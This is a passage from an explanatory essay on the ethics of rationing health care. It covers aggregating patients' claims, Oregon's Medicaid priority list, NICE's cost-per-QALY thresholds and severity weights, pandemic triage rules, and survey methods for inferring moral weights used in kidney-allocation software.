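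The hospital could instead consider all three options together. The dying patient's claim is then the strongest, so the fingers do not count and the hospital saves the legs. But if the dying patient is transferred elsewhere, the fingers count again and the hospital should save them. The choice between legs and fingers therefore depends on someone who needs neither treatment, much as Beth's treatment depended on a vial that nobody was going to use.

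Defenders of the view answer by distinguishing which outcome is better from which option we ought to choose, and Tomlin finds their answer convincing. If one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, it is very hard to deny that the first is better than the third. But what we ought to choose may depend on who would lose out, so it need not follow the same pattern. Saving fingers while someone dies is, in a morally important sense, a different act from saving fingers while ten people lose their legs. Once we describe the options this fully, the circle disappears, because no option appears twice. The answer resembles the reply to Diamond's coin, in which the injustice to Bob counted as part of the outcome.

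Tomlin adds that utilitarians need the same move. Suppose three people want a prize that only one can have. Everyone else would be happiest if the first person won, then the second, then the third. But the third would be miserable if he lost to the first in particular. Utilitarians should then choose the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. To avoid this circle, they have to say that giving the first person the prize is a different option when it upsets the third.

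Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve's attempt to deal with the cyclic choices fails. Even if it succeeds, a health service that relies on it can work out what to do from any given set of options, but cannot draw up a single list of treatments in order of priority and work down it. A derivation had to include a complete and consistent ranking of that kind.

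Tomlin raises a different objection, about groups whose members face different harms. Such groups are normal in medicine, because patients with the same disease are not all equally ill. Suppose a hospital can save either one dying patient or ten people who would each lose a leg, and that it should save the legs. Then 100 people who would each lose a finger join each group. If we compare each claim with the strongest one on the other side, the fingers in the dying patient's group count, because they compete with legs, but the fingers in the other group do not, because they compete with a life. The 100 fingers that count outweigh the ten legs even without the dying patient's claim, so the hospital should now switch to the dying patient's group, although both groups gained the same claims.

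We could instead compare each claim with the strongest one on either side. The fingers would then count for nothing, and the hospital would still save the legs. But suppose the choice is between 100 fingers and ten legs, and the hospital should save the fingers. If a dying patient joins the people with injured fingers, the finger claims stop counting, and the ten legs outweigh the one life. Adding someone in greater danger to the group would lead the hospital to abandon it. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends and extends the view in response to Tomlin, so the question remains open. But a rule that looked like common sense with one life and many headaches now needs further rules about which claims to compare, and the original judgements do not determine those rules.

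### The missing numbers

In each of Daniels's three problems, the extreme positions are easier to derive than the ones in between. A hospital can give Alice and Betty equal chances or choose the better outcome. It can maximise benefit or always help the worst off, and it can add up every benefit or none. None of these rules requires an extra number, and all of them have serious defenders. But most people reject them in at least some cases, and then they have to decide how unequal two claims must be before a lottery is wrong, how much more a QALY should count when it goes to someone worse off, or which injuries can count against a life. General principles rule out some answers but leave a wide range. A hospital can pick an answer within that range and apply it consistently, but picking one is a value judgement of the kind that deriving values from first principles was supposed to make unnecessary.

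## What happened when governments rationed by formula or by stated principles?

Governments had to ration health care even though philosophers had not agreed on the missing numbers. From the late 1980s, several tried to do it openly, some with a formula and some with a list of principles. Oregon's formula was the most ambitious.

### Oregon's first list

In 1987 the Oregon legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid. The money would have helped a few dozen patients, and legislators preferred to spend it on basic care for many more people. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family was still raising money for a bone-marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was president of the state senate, defended the decision, arguing that the state already rationed care by leaving many poor people out of Medicaid, and that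 covering everyone below the poverty line for fewer treatments would be fairer. A 1989 law adopted his idea. An 11-member commission would rank treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list the state could afford to go but could not change the order.

The commission's first list, in May 1990, covered about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments. The commission divided each treatment's cost by the QALYs it would add, using quality weights from a telephone survey of about 1,000 Oregonians. Hadorn (1991), in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, picked out some adjacent rankings that many people found absurd.

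| Rank | Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality | Years it lasts | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | $118 |
| 372 | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | $118 |
| 376 | Splints for a painful jaw joint | $98 | 0.16 | 5 | $122 |
| 377 | Surgery for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $122 |

(The inputs are rounded, so they do not give the last column exactly.)

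Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, can both kill, but the formula was working as designed. The state could cap about 105 teeth for the price of one operation for ectopic pregnancy, and those caps together add about 34 QALYs, as many as the operation does. 73,000 headaches outweighed a young woman's life through the same kind of addition.

Hadorn blamed the conflict on the rule of rescue, the ethicist Albert Jonsen's term for the strong urge to save an identifiable person from death whatever it costs. Hadorn argued that people cannot stand by when they can see that someone's life is in danger and an effective treatment exists. He thought the public would reject any rationing plan that ignored this.

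The rule of rescue explains the reaction to Coby Howard's death better than the reaction to the list, because the list did not involve any identified patients. People may have objected to the list because death is so much worse than a damaged tooth, or because they did not think that small benefits to many people could add up to the value of saving a life. The explanation matters for policy. A health service has some reason to resist a preference for identified patients, because unidentified patients lose just as much. It has less reason to resist the view that severe harms deserve extra weight.

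### Reordering by hand

The commission gave up ranking by cost-effectiveness. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked by judgement. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, and treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Maternity care and preventive care for children ranked near the top. Within each category, the commission ordered treatments mainly by how much they help, then manually moved any that still seemed out of place. The new list, in February 1991, had 709 lines, with surgery for appendicitis now near the top, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587.

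Oregon needed federal permission because its plan departed from Medicaid's rules. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, refused permission on the grounds that the plan conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the ranking relied partly on a survey in which members of the public had rated life with a disability. Oregon removed the survey ratings and revised the list. The Clinton administration approved the plan with conditions in 1993, and the plan began in 1994.

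By then little was left of the original formula, and the plan did not ration much. Jacobs, Marmor and Oberlander (1999), in *The Oregon Health Plan and the Political Paradox of Rationing*, report that the list saved only about 2% of the programme's costs over its first five years. The plan extended coverage to more than 100,000 people, but most of the money came from other sources, including new taxes.

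### Were the values or the data at fault?

In 1991 David Eddy, a doctor who wrote widely about medical decisions, questioned whether cost-effectiveness analysis had failed in Oregon, because he thought the commission had not given it a fair test. Many of the cost figures were poor, and single lines on the list grouped patients whose illnesses differed greatly in severity. Hadorn thought that the method itself was wrong and that better data would not have fixed it.

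The table partly supports both. A gain of 0.71 looks low for an operation that saves the life of an otherwise healthy woman. If we raise it to 1, the surgery costs only $84 per QALY and ranks well above tooth capping. But a $20 remedy that adds a quarter of a QALY by relieving a minor complaint would cost $80 per QALY and still rank higher. Better data can change which small benefits outrank a life-saving operation, but some probably always will.

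A defender of the formula could also reply that tooth capping and surgery for ectopic pregnancy, at about $118 per QALY, are both extremely good value, and any sensible budget would cover both. On this view, the order matters only near the line where the money runs out and should not be read as a ranking of importance. This is a good reply to the famous examples, but it helps less when the budget is small, because the line could then fall between ranks 371 and 372, and the state would cap teeth while women died of ectopic pregnancies. The commission had good reason to doubt its data, but it responded by replacing the method, which suggests that its members would have rejected even a list based on perfect data.

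### Principles without a formula

Some European governments began with principles instead. A Norwegian commission led by the theologian Inge Lønning recommended in 1987 that severity of illness be the main criterion, and sorted care into five levels, from emergencies down to treatments with no proven benefit. Norway then guaranteed treatment within six months to patients on the second level. Hospitals differed widely in how many patients they put on that level, so the principle did not ensure that hospitals treated similar cases alike.

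In 1991, a Dutch committee led by the cardiologist Dunning proposed four tests for including a treatment in the basic insurance package. The treatment had to be necessary, effective and efficient, and it had to be one that people could not reasonably pay for themselves. The committee thought adult dental care failed the last test. But most treatments are effective for some patients and useless for others, so the tests rarely excluded a whole service.

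Sweden's commission, which finished in 1995, ranked human dignity first, then need and solidarity, then cost-efficiency, in strict order. It wanted to use cost-efficiency mainly to choose between treatments for the same condition. With a strict order, no one has to say how many QALYs for one group are worth one QALY for a sicker group. But a health service that followed the order literally would have to spend heavily on tiny benefits for those in greatest need, which is the objection Harsanyi raised to maximin. In practice, someone has to decide when a need is small enough, or a treatment weak enough, to stop spending.

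In 1996, the Danish Council of Ethics set out several goals for the health service but no rule for ranking treatments. Holm (1998), in *Goodbye to the Simple Solutions*, saw this as part of a wider change. In what he called the first phase, governments hoped that a rational system of rules would produce the right priorities and that people would accept decisions because they followed from the rules. He argued that these systems failed partly because health care has several aims and nobody has shown how to combine them. In the second phase, attention moved to how priorities are set, especially whether the process is open and the people in charge are accountable for it.

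Holm's account fits Norway well, where a second Lønning commission in 1997 gave groups of specialists a larger role in setting priorities. It fits England less well, because NICE, which the government set up the year after his article appeared, has relied on a numerical threshold for most of its history.

### Where NICE's number came from

The government gave NICE no explicit threshold in 1999. NICE formally adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). The range reflected what NICE's committees had tended to accept until then, and NICE considered it a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. Using past decisions as the standard for future ones made decisions more consistent, but it could not show that the earlier ones had been right.

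NICE soon added exceptions. From 2009 its committees could accept roughly £50,000 per QALY for treatments that added at least three months to the lives of patients who would otherwise live less than two years. In 2022 NICE replaced this rule with weights for severity. It measures severity by patients' shortfall, which is the estimated difference between the QALYs they would have had without the disease and the QALYs they will have with it on existing treatment.

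| QALYs lost | Share of remaining QALYs lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 | Under 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95% or more | 1.7 |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. Suppose a woman of 25 could expect 22 more QALYs in normal health, but her disease leaves her with three. (The figure is only 22 because NICE counts later years for less than earlier ones.) She loses 19 QALYs, so her weight is 1.7. A man of 82 who could expect five QALYs, and whose disease leaves him with 0.2, loses only 4.8, but that is 96% of what he could expect, so his weight is also 1.7. Counting the QALYs lost favours the young, who have more to lose, while counting the share lost protects the old, and NICE avoided choosing between them by using both. Neither measure counts ill health that a patient has already lived through, which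 John and colleagues would include.

NICE set the weights, including the 1.7, so that the new system would cost about as much overall as the end-of-life rule. A bigger budget for the exception would have produced a bigger weight. Matching the old cost is a sensible way to control spending, but it does not show that a QALY for a very sick patient is worth 1.7 times as much as a QALY for anyone else.

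NICE uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for some treatments of very rare diseases. It explains this by the difficulty of developing medicines and gathering evidence for so few patients. This reason concerns the cost of making drugs, and two equally ill people can have very different prospects of treatment because one has a rarer disease.

### Who raised the threshold, and why

The standard range stayed the same until April 2026, when it rose to £25,000–£35,000. Ministers made that decision, whereas previously only NICE's board could change the threshold, and it had to justify any change by the effects on health and social care. The Department of Health and Social Care wanted ministers to be able to consider other things, including trade and drug companies' investment. Its main example was the deal on medicine prices that Britain had announced with the United States on 1 December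 2025.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) summarises 203 responses to the government's consultation on giving ministers this power. Many people feared political interference and a threat to NICE's independence, and some expected a net loss of health. About three-quarters opposed letting NICE change its methods on a minister's orders without consulting anyone. Businesses were much more favourable to extending the power to all NICE guidance on health spending. The government went ahead but limited the power to certain kinds of guidance. It argued that elected politicians should set the threshold because it determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, while NICE should stay free to judge each treatment.

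If no expert can derive the threshold, ministers have a better claim to choose it than an appointed board, because voters can remove them. That supports their right to choose a number, but it doesn't show that they chose well. Someone might also favor a higher threshold because they think the NHS should pay more for health, or because they think it should pay more to keep drug companies investing in Britain. The second is not a reason to think that a QALY is worth more than before.

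The change applies only to technology appraisals, which mostly cover medicines. So the NHS may now pay more for a QALY from a new drug than from a service that NICE assesses in a clinical guideline. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year, on top of the 70 or so it already recommends, and does not plan to revisit earlier refusals. In November 2026 the drug industry's trade body estimated that the rise could help 15,000 patients a year (Marshall 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). If the £13,000 estimate is right, other patients could easily lose more health than these patients gain.

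### New weights for quality of life

In August 2026 NICE also changed the quality weights, which matters more than the new threshold for some treatments. The old weights came from a 1993 survey and were based on a questionnaire that let patients report only three levels of problems with things like walking or pain. The new questionnaire has five levels, and its weights come from a survey for which researchers planned to question 1,200 people (NICE, 2025). NICE argued that the population, health care and survey methods had changed since the 1990s.

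The new weights are higher for nearly all health states, and rise most for the worst ones. This makes it more valuable to keep a sick person alive but less valuable to make that person well, as happened when Maya's weight rose from 0.8 to 0.95. Here is an invented example with two drugs.

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pain drug: ten years at better quality | From 0.4 to 0.7, gaining 3 QALYs | From 0.6 to 0.8, gaining 2 QALYs |
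| Cost per QALY if it costs £75,000 | £25,000 | £37,500 |
| Cancer drug: two more years of life | At 0.6, gaining 1.2 QALYs | At 0.7, gaining 1.4 QALYs |
| Cost per QALY if it costs £42,000 | £35,000 | £30,000 |

In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) estimated the effects of the switch by recalculating 39 past NICE decisions. They converted the old quality weights in NICE's economic models into new ones and changed nothing else. In all 17 decisions about cancer treatments, the estimated benefit rose, and the cost per QALY fell by 11% on average. In all 11 decisions about non-cancer treatments that did not extend life, the estimated benefit fell, and the cost per QALY rose by 61% on average. Results were mixed for the 11 non-cancer treatments that both extended and improved life. The study converted old answers statistically because patients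 had not filled in the new questionnaire for these decisions.

The higher threshold does not make up for this. A treatment that improves life without extending it, and that used to cost £20,000 per QALY, would now cost about £32,000 per QALY on average. That would move it from the bottom of the old threshold range to near the top of the new one. Lamb, writing for the drug industry's trade body, warned that patients could lose access to such medicines.

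*Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research group OHE, points out the odd result that the new quality weights favour many of the end-of-life treatments that lost priority when severity weights replaced the earlier rule. Someone could consistently believe that a dying patient's extra months deserve no extra weight and that ordinary QALY calculations used to undervalue them. But NICE made the two changes separately, and the 1,200 people surveyed were not asked to decide the combined effect on cancer care.

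### The case of lenacapavir

In September 2026, after both changes, NICE issued a draft decision against lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV. Cost was one problem. Hits Radio's *Spending watchdog recommends against rolling out HIV prevention jab on the NHS* reports that NICE was also unsure how closely trial participants resembled the people who would use the drug in Britain, and how many would choose injections over pills.

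The second uncertainty matters because pills already work well for people who take them reliably, so the injection adds little for them. It could add a lot for someone who is homeless or in prison and often misses doses, so the same price can be good value for one group and poor value for another. NICE had approved an earlier injection, cabotegravir, only for people who could not use pills effectively, about 1,000 a year. Gilead, which makes lenacapavir, would not accept a similar limit because it expected wider benefits, according to Collins.

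The threshold also works as a bargaining position. If a drug adds 0.1 QALYs per person, a service with a limit of £35,000 per QALY can pay up to £3,500 more per person than it pays now, and a company that wants approval has to lower its price to fit. The public could not follow the bargaining in this case because Gilead's offer was confidential. The chief executive of the Terrence Higgins Trust, an HIV charity, asked Gilead to compromise on price, NICE on how it assesses prevention, and NHS England on how much it would buy. He also appealed to the goal of ending new HIV transmissions in England by 2030, which is not a separate consideration under a limit on cost per QALY.

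In late October, lenacapavir was still unavailable for HIV prevention, and National AIDS Trust's *Lenacapavir could be a game-changer for HIV prevention* (2026) announced a joint letter from 19 organisations to NICE, Gilead and the NHS in England and Wales. NICE planned to consider the drug again on 3 November. A lower price could settle this case without changing anyone's view of what a QALY is worth.

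### Age and prognosis in the pandemic

Bargaining over price could not solve the shortage of ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic, and many countries had to write rules within weeks. *Pluralism and Allocation of Limited Resources* (Wilkinson, 2023) compares some of them. The French society of intensive-care doctors aimed first to prevent the most deaths and then to save the most years of life. Belgian guidelines put medical urgency first and, in an early version, considered a lottery between patients with equally urgent needs. Guidance from the University of Pittsburgh, which several US states used, started from the chance of surviving the illness. It gave lower priority to patients who would probably die within five years anyway, and used age only to break ties. Some other US guidelines prohibited any use of age or disability, and some let the officers making the decisions know only how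 ill patients were and whether they were already on a ventilator.

Suppose two patients need the last ventilator and have the same chance of surviving with it. One is 40. The other is 75, would live another ten years, and will need it slightly sooner. The French aims favour the younger patient, who has more years to gain. The Pittsburgh guidance also favours the younger patient, but only because everything else is equal. The Belgian guidelines favour the older patient, whose need is more urgent. Under a rule that ignores both age and small differences in urgency, neither has priority.

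Not all of this variation came from differences in values. Wilkinson notes that countries also differed in their resources, laws and scientific advice. But the Pittsburgh guidelines and the stricter US ones applied in the same country at the same time.

Britain's experience resembled Oregon's. In March 2020 NICE advised doctors to assess patients on a frailty scale when deciding whether to admit them to intensive care. Frailty helps predict who will survive, but the scale measured it partly by how much help people needed with daily life, so it could count against a young person with a stable disability. After campaigners threatened legal action, NICE quickly changed the guidance to tell doctors not to use the scale for such patients.

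For vaccines, Britain instead gave older people priority. Care-home residents and their carers came first, then the oldest people and front-line health workers, then younger groups in turn, because the aim was to protect those most likely to die. A country trying to prevent deaths can therefore give old people high priority for one resource and low priority for another. Indonesia, which faced the same virus with fewer doses, began by vaccinating adults under 60.

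## Can the values be read off what people choose?

Oregon's commissioners ended up ranking treatments by judgement, and NICE chose severity weights that would keep its spending about the same. Another way to set weights is preference elicitation, in which researchers ask people what they would choose in a range of cases and infer the weights from their answers.

Researchers have to infer the weights people give to patients' features because people can rarely state them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about which patients should get a kidney. Many said they weighed the patients' features, but when asked for the weights, they could only say which features mattered more.

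### From answers to weights

A person trade-off question asks how many people one programme would have to help to be as good as another. Suppose programme A would raise 100 very sick people from a quality of life of 0.2 to 0.4 for a year, and programme B would raise less sick people from 0.6 to 0.8 for a year. Each person helped gains 0.2 QALYs under either programme. If a respondent says the programmes are equally good when B helps 200 people, she gives a QALY for the sicker group twice the weight of a QALY for the less sick group. Arguments from principle left this weight open, so a method that produces a number is appealing.

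In a discrete choice experiment, researchers describe each option by several features and vary them from one question to the next. In *An empirical comparison of methods for analyzing correlated data*, for example, people chose between a bowel-cancer test that used stool samples and one that used a tube and camera. The tests differed in discomfort, preparation and accuracy. Researchers then use a statistical model to find the feature weights that best predict people's choices.

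Suppose researchers ran such a survey about the liver that a student of 19 and a teacher of 45 both need. With it, the student would live eight more years and the teacher 20. If the model gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 0.05 for each year by which one patient is younger than the other, the teacher gets 1.2 points for gaining 12 more years than the student, and the student gets 1.3 for being 26 years younger. The student leads by 0.1 points, and a standard model would predict that about 52% of people would choose the student.

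Paired comparison is a simpler method in which people choose between two complete descriptions of patients. A model then scores each description by how often people choose it and over which others. All three methods assume that people have fairly stable values and that their answers reveal those values, apart from some random error.

### What people say about equity and age

In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts in medical decision making to choose a screening test for people at low risk of colon cancer. The budget would pay either for a cheaper test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, or for a more effective test for half of them, which would save 1,100. Fifty-six percent of the jurors, 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the decision experts chose the test for everyone.

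Most of those who chose to test everyone gave equity as their reason. A smaller number thought that testing only half the population was politically impossible, or that 100 lives was too small a gain to justify it. The belief that a policy is politically impossible is a prediction, not a value, but the percentages combine both kinds of answer.

It is also unclear which principles people accept when they give the equity answers. If a lottery decided who got the better test, everyone's chance of being saved would be 10% higher than if everyone got the cheaper test. Under the Pareto principle in Harsanyi's theorem, the better test would then be preferable, at least if people cared only about their chance of survival. People who still preferred the cheaper test either reject that principle for risky options, as some egalitarians do, or imagined that the half who got the better test would be chosen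 less fairly than by lottery.

A single question also doesn't show how much weight someone gives to equal coverage. A respondent who chose the test for everyone would give up 100 lives for equal coverage, but might not give up 200 or 500. To find the limit, researchers would have to keep raising the number until the respondent switched.

The largest set of answers about age comes from the Moral Machine, an online game published in 2018 in which players chose whom a driverless car should spare. Savulescu reports that it collected over 40 million choices. The strongest preference was for saving humans over animals, followed by saving more people and then saving the young. The players were self-selected, and they were making choices about car accidents rather than patients.

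Savulescu's team asked members of the public how to allocate ventilators and intensive-care beds. People strongly preferred to save the younger of two patients even when both would live equally long afterwards, such as a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each gain 20 years. Under Harris's fair innings argument, those two would have equal priority because both are under 70. But Savulescu adds that people in some societies, including East Asian ones, do not prefer to save the young. A weight for age based on public preferences would therefore depend on whom researchers ask.

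### Breaking ties between kidney patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to build survey answers into software. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors don't suit them can swap donors. Ann and Bob can swap, for example, if Ann's donor suits Bob and Bob's donor suits Ann. Computers work out which combination of swaps gives the most transplants. Several combinations often tie, and the team wanted to break these ties using people's values.

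They ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017 with people recruited online. First, 100 people each listed four features of patients that ought to count and four that ought not to. Age was the most popular (80 for, 10 against), though the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as drinking, came next (53 to 5), followed by general health (44 to 9). The team kept these three features and gave each two levels, which makes eight possible patients. Another 289 people then chose between the patients in all 28 pairs.

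The team turned the answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that:

Probability of choosing A over B = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest score at 1.

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
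| 30 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that people would choose the first patient over the second 81% of the time (1 ÷ 1.236). Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than cancer did. Together they outweighed being 40 years younger, since the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored higher than the 30-year-old with both problems.

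These scores measure how reliably people prefer one patient, not how much more important they think it is to save that patient. The first patient scores more than four times as high as the second, but Freedman and colleagues warn that saving the first need not be four times as important. If everyone thought the first patient's claim was slightly stronger, nearly everyone would choose that patient, and the gap between the scores would be even larger.

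The software first found the largest possible number of transplants. Among the combinations that reached this number, it then picked the one whose patients had the highest total score. It never reduced the number of transplants to favour a higher-scoring patient, because the survey had no question about whether saving two high-scoring patients was better than saving three low-scoring ones.

In simulations of five years of matching, the old and new software each found a match for about 62% of patients. The old software treated all eight types alike, while the new software matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. The three types with the highest scores gained substantially, and the three with the lowest scores lost. Nearly all the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, since other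 pairs usually had enough possible swaps.

The team then replaced the scores with numbers in the same order but almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results barely changed. This is encouraging for a tie-breaker, which needs only the right order. But a health service that has to trade the number of patients it saves against how badly off they are also needs to know the size of the weights. Because the size made almost no difference here, the experiment did not show that surveys can supply the missing numbers.

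Freedman and colleagues advised against using their scores in a real kidney exchange. Their respondents might not represent the public, two patient ages were too few, and people should first hear from experts on questions such as how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. They also wanted patients, donors and surgeons to take part. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), addressed differences between people's preferences. The US transplant network later asked stakeholders to compare goals in pairs when weighting its own organ scores. Several members of the original team later tested whether people's answers mean what the method assumes.

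### When people would rather toss a coin

People who took the survey behind the kidney software had to choose one patient every time. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups the same 15 questions about which patient should get a kidney. The first group, of 60 people, had to choose a patient. The second, of 62, could also say that a coin flip should decide, and did so in 275 of 930 answers.

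Designers often assume that people are undecided only when two options seem about equal. If so, splitting the coin tosses evenly between the patients should give the same result as forcing everyone to choose. In the group that had to choose, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient. In the group that could opt for a coin toss, that patient's share is 77% if we split the coin tosses and 89% if we leave them out, so neither method reproduces the forced choices.

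Letting people decline to choose can change which patient wins. In a hypothetical example, 16 people must choose between patients X and Y, and X wins by ten votes to six. When the same people may decline to choose, X gets four votes, Y gets five and seven are undecided. Y is now ahead, but nobody can say what the group wants without knowing why the seven did not choose.

Forced choices can also exaggerate small differences. McElfresh and colleagues consistently found that when two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker. When people could toss a coin instead, most did. If 95 out of 100 people pick the lighter drinker, the Bradley-Terry model gives that patient a score 19 times as high, even though most of them would rather ignore the difference.

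In a larger survey, the team tried to explain the coin tosses of 106 people. A model in which people toss when the patients seem close was the best fit for 29 of them, and one in which people toss when both patients seem highly deserving was the best fit for 22. No model was the best fit for even a third of the group. Other people may toss a coin because they do not want to be responsible for a death. Software should probably respond differently to these reasons. Someone who thinks a lottery is fair wants the software to hold one, but someone who does not want the responsibility may just want another person to decide. (Language models express indecision far less often than people do in such cases, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).)

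### Different answers on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people about the same kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which appeared every time, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people.

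When one patient had a clearly stronger claim, people gave the same answer over 99% of the time. In contested cases, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. In one contested case, patient A would gain ten years, had waited five and supported an elderly relative. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. Patient A received 53% of the answers, and people departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six repeated cases consistently.

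People took longer over the answers that differed from their usual ones, so carelessness does not seem to explain them. They changed their answers most when their other choices suggested that they rated the two patients about equally.

People understandably waver over close calls, but this is a serious problem for inferring their values from their choices. Almost everyone would give a kidney to someone who gains 20 years rather than five when little else differs, so researchers learn little from that choice about how much people value a year of life. To find out how many years of waiting people would trade for a year of life, researchers need cases close to the point where they would switch, and their answers are least stable there.

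Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Two models of the same person, fitted to answers from different days, agreed on about 80% of possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from the fitting, since even models of an imaginary person who always followed one rule agreed on only 89%.

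Averaging over many people removes some of this noise, but it can leave a bias in the weights. Suppose 80 out of 100 people really favour patient A over patient B, and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 15% of the time. About 71 will choose A, so A's score falls from 4 times B's to about 2.4 times. The order is still right, so a tie-breaker would work as before, but a rule that used the size of the scores would give A too little weight.

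Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. The patients now differed in up to eight ways, including past violent crimes. On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Models trained on the choices of the least stable people had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than those for the most stable, and also tended to get worse over time.

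Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. Someone who has stopped looking at waiting time by the fifth session may have decided that it doesn't matter, or may just be tired. Software should follow the later answers in one case and the earlier ones in the other, but the choices look the same. The authors conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. (All these participants were lay people making imaginary decisions. Transplant doctors might be steadier, or might waver over different cases.)

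### One weight, several reasons

In the 20 interviews, many participants thought that time on the waiting list should count, but for different reasons. Some took it as a sign of urgency, others wanted to recognise how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it was fair to serve people in order. A survey would give all of them a positive weight for waiting time. That weight would leave out their reasons, which might lead them to disagree about a patient who had spent years on dialysis before joining the list.

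Drinking raises a similar problem. One participant wanted to know whether patients had their drinking under control, because that affects how well a transplant would work. Another thought past behaviour should count if patients had known the risk. These two participants might agree about a current heavy drinker but disagree about someone who stopped ten years ago. The scores in the kidney exchange study do not show whether people were predicting the transplant's result or blaming the patient, and that distinction matters most in deciding whether personal responsibility should count.

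Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that do not fit a simple weighted sum. One of them counted only whether a patient had any children, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two do. Suppose having any number of children is worth one point to her. A model that adds a fixed amount per child, fitted to patients with no children, one child and two, would give half a point for each child, which is too little for the first and too much for the second.

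Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that the hours a patient could work should not matter, then began using them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. After choosing, another participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." With only 20 people, these counts show that such reasoning exists but not how common it is. The interviewers had also picked two of the three cases because people had wavered over them in Boerstler's study.

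Someone who changes her answer while explaining it may be improving it, so a survey that records only her first answer could miss the better one. Keswani and colleagues suggest that discussion may give a better picture of what people finally think, but the result would then depend partly on the interviewer's questions.

In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) tried to make the models more like human reasoning. Their model first learns how a person simplifies each feature, for example by treating any number of children as the same, and then combines the simplified features to compare the patients. In the kidney cases, it predicted choices at least as well as earlier models, and its rules are easier to read than those of a neural network. A participant could look at her own rule and decide whether she agrees with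 it, which is more useful than a better prediction. But an accurate description of someone's rule does not show that the rule is fair.

### Popular prejudice

People can be completely consistent in holding an unjust preference. Freedman and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by asking respondents which features should count. Most thought race should not, so the team left it out of the patients' descriptions, and the software could not learn to use it directly. The software could still disadvantage a group indirectly if, for example, drinking or poor health were more common in that group.

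This filter also removes only the prejudices that people reject in themselves. The team dropped any feature that more people opposed than supported. A patient's contribution to society passed that test by seven to three, and a criminal record passed by nine to four. The team left both out of the final survey only because few people had mentioned them. If a few dozen more respondents had mentioned contribution to society, the software might have used one of the Seattle committee's criteria.

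In surveys by Savulescu's team, people also preferred to save non-disabled patients over disabled ones. A health service that took its weights directly from such answers would adopt a preference that many people regard as discrimination. If a large majority supported the preference, this would be worse for disabled patients, who would have less chance of changing the rule.

Harris thinks public preferences should have no influence on such decisions. He called the Moral Machine "useless", and the idea that people's preferences might decide who lives "outrageous in the extreme". He thinks anyone who resolves a moral dilemma has to show how they weighed the considerations and give good reasons for the result. The Moral Machine's forty million answers came without reasons, so they do not meet this standard.

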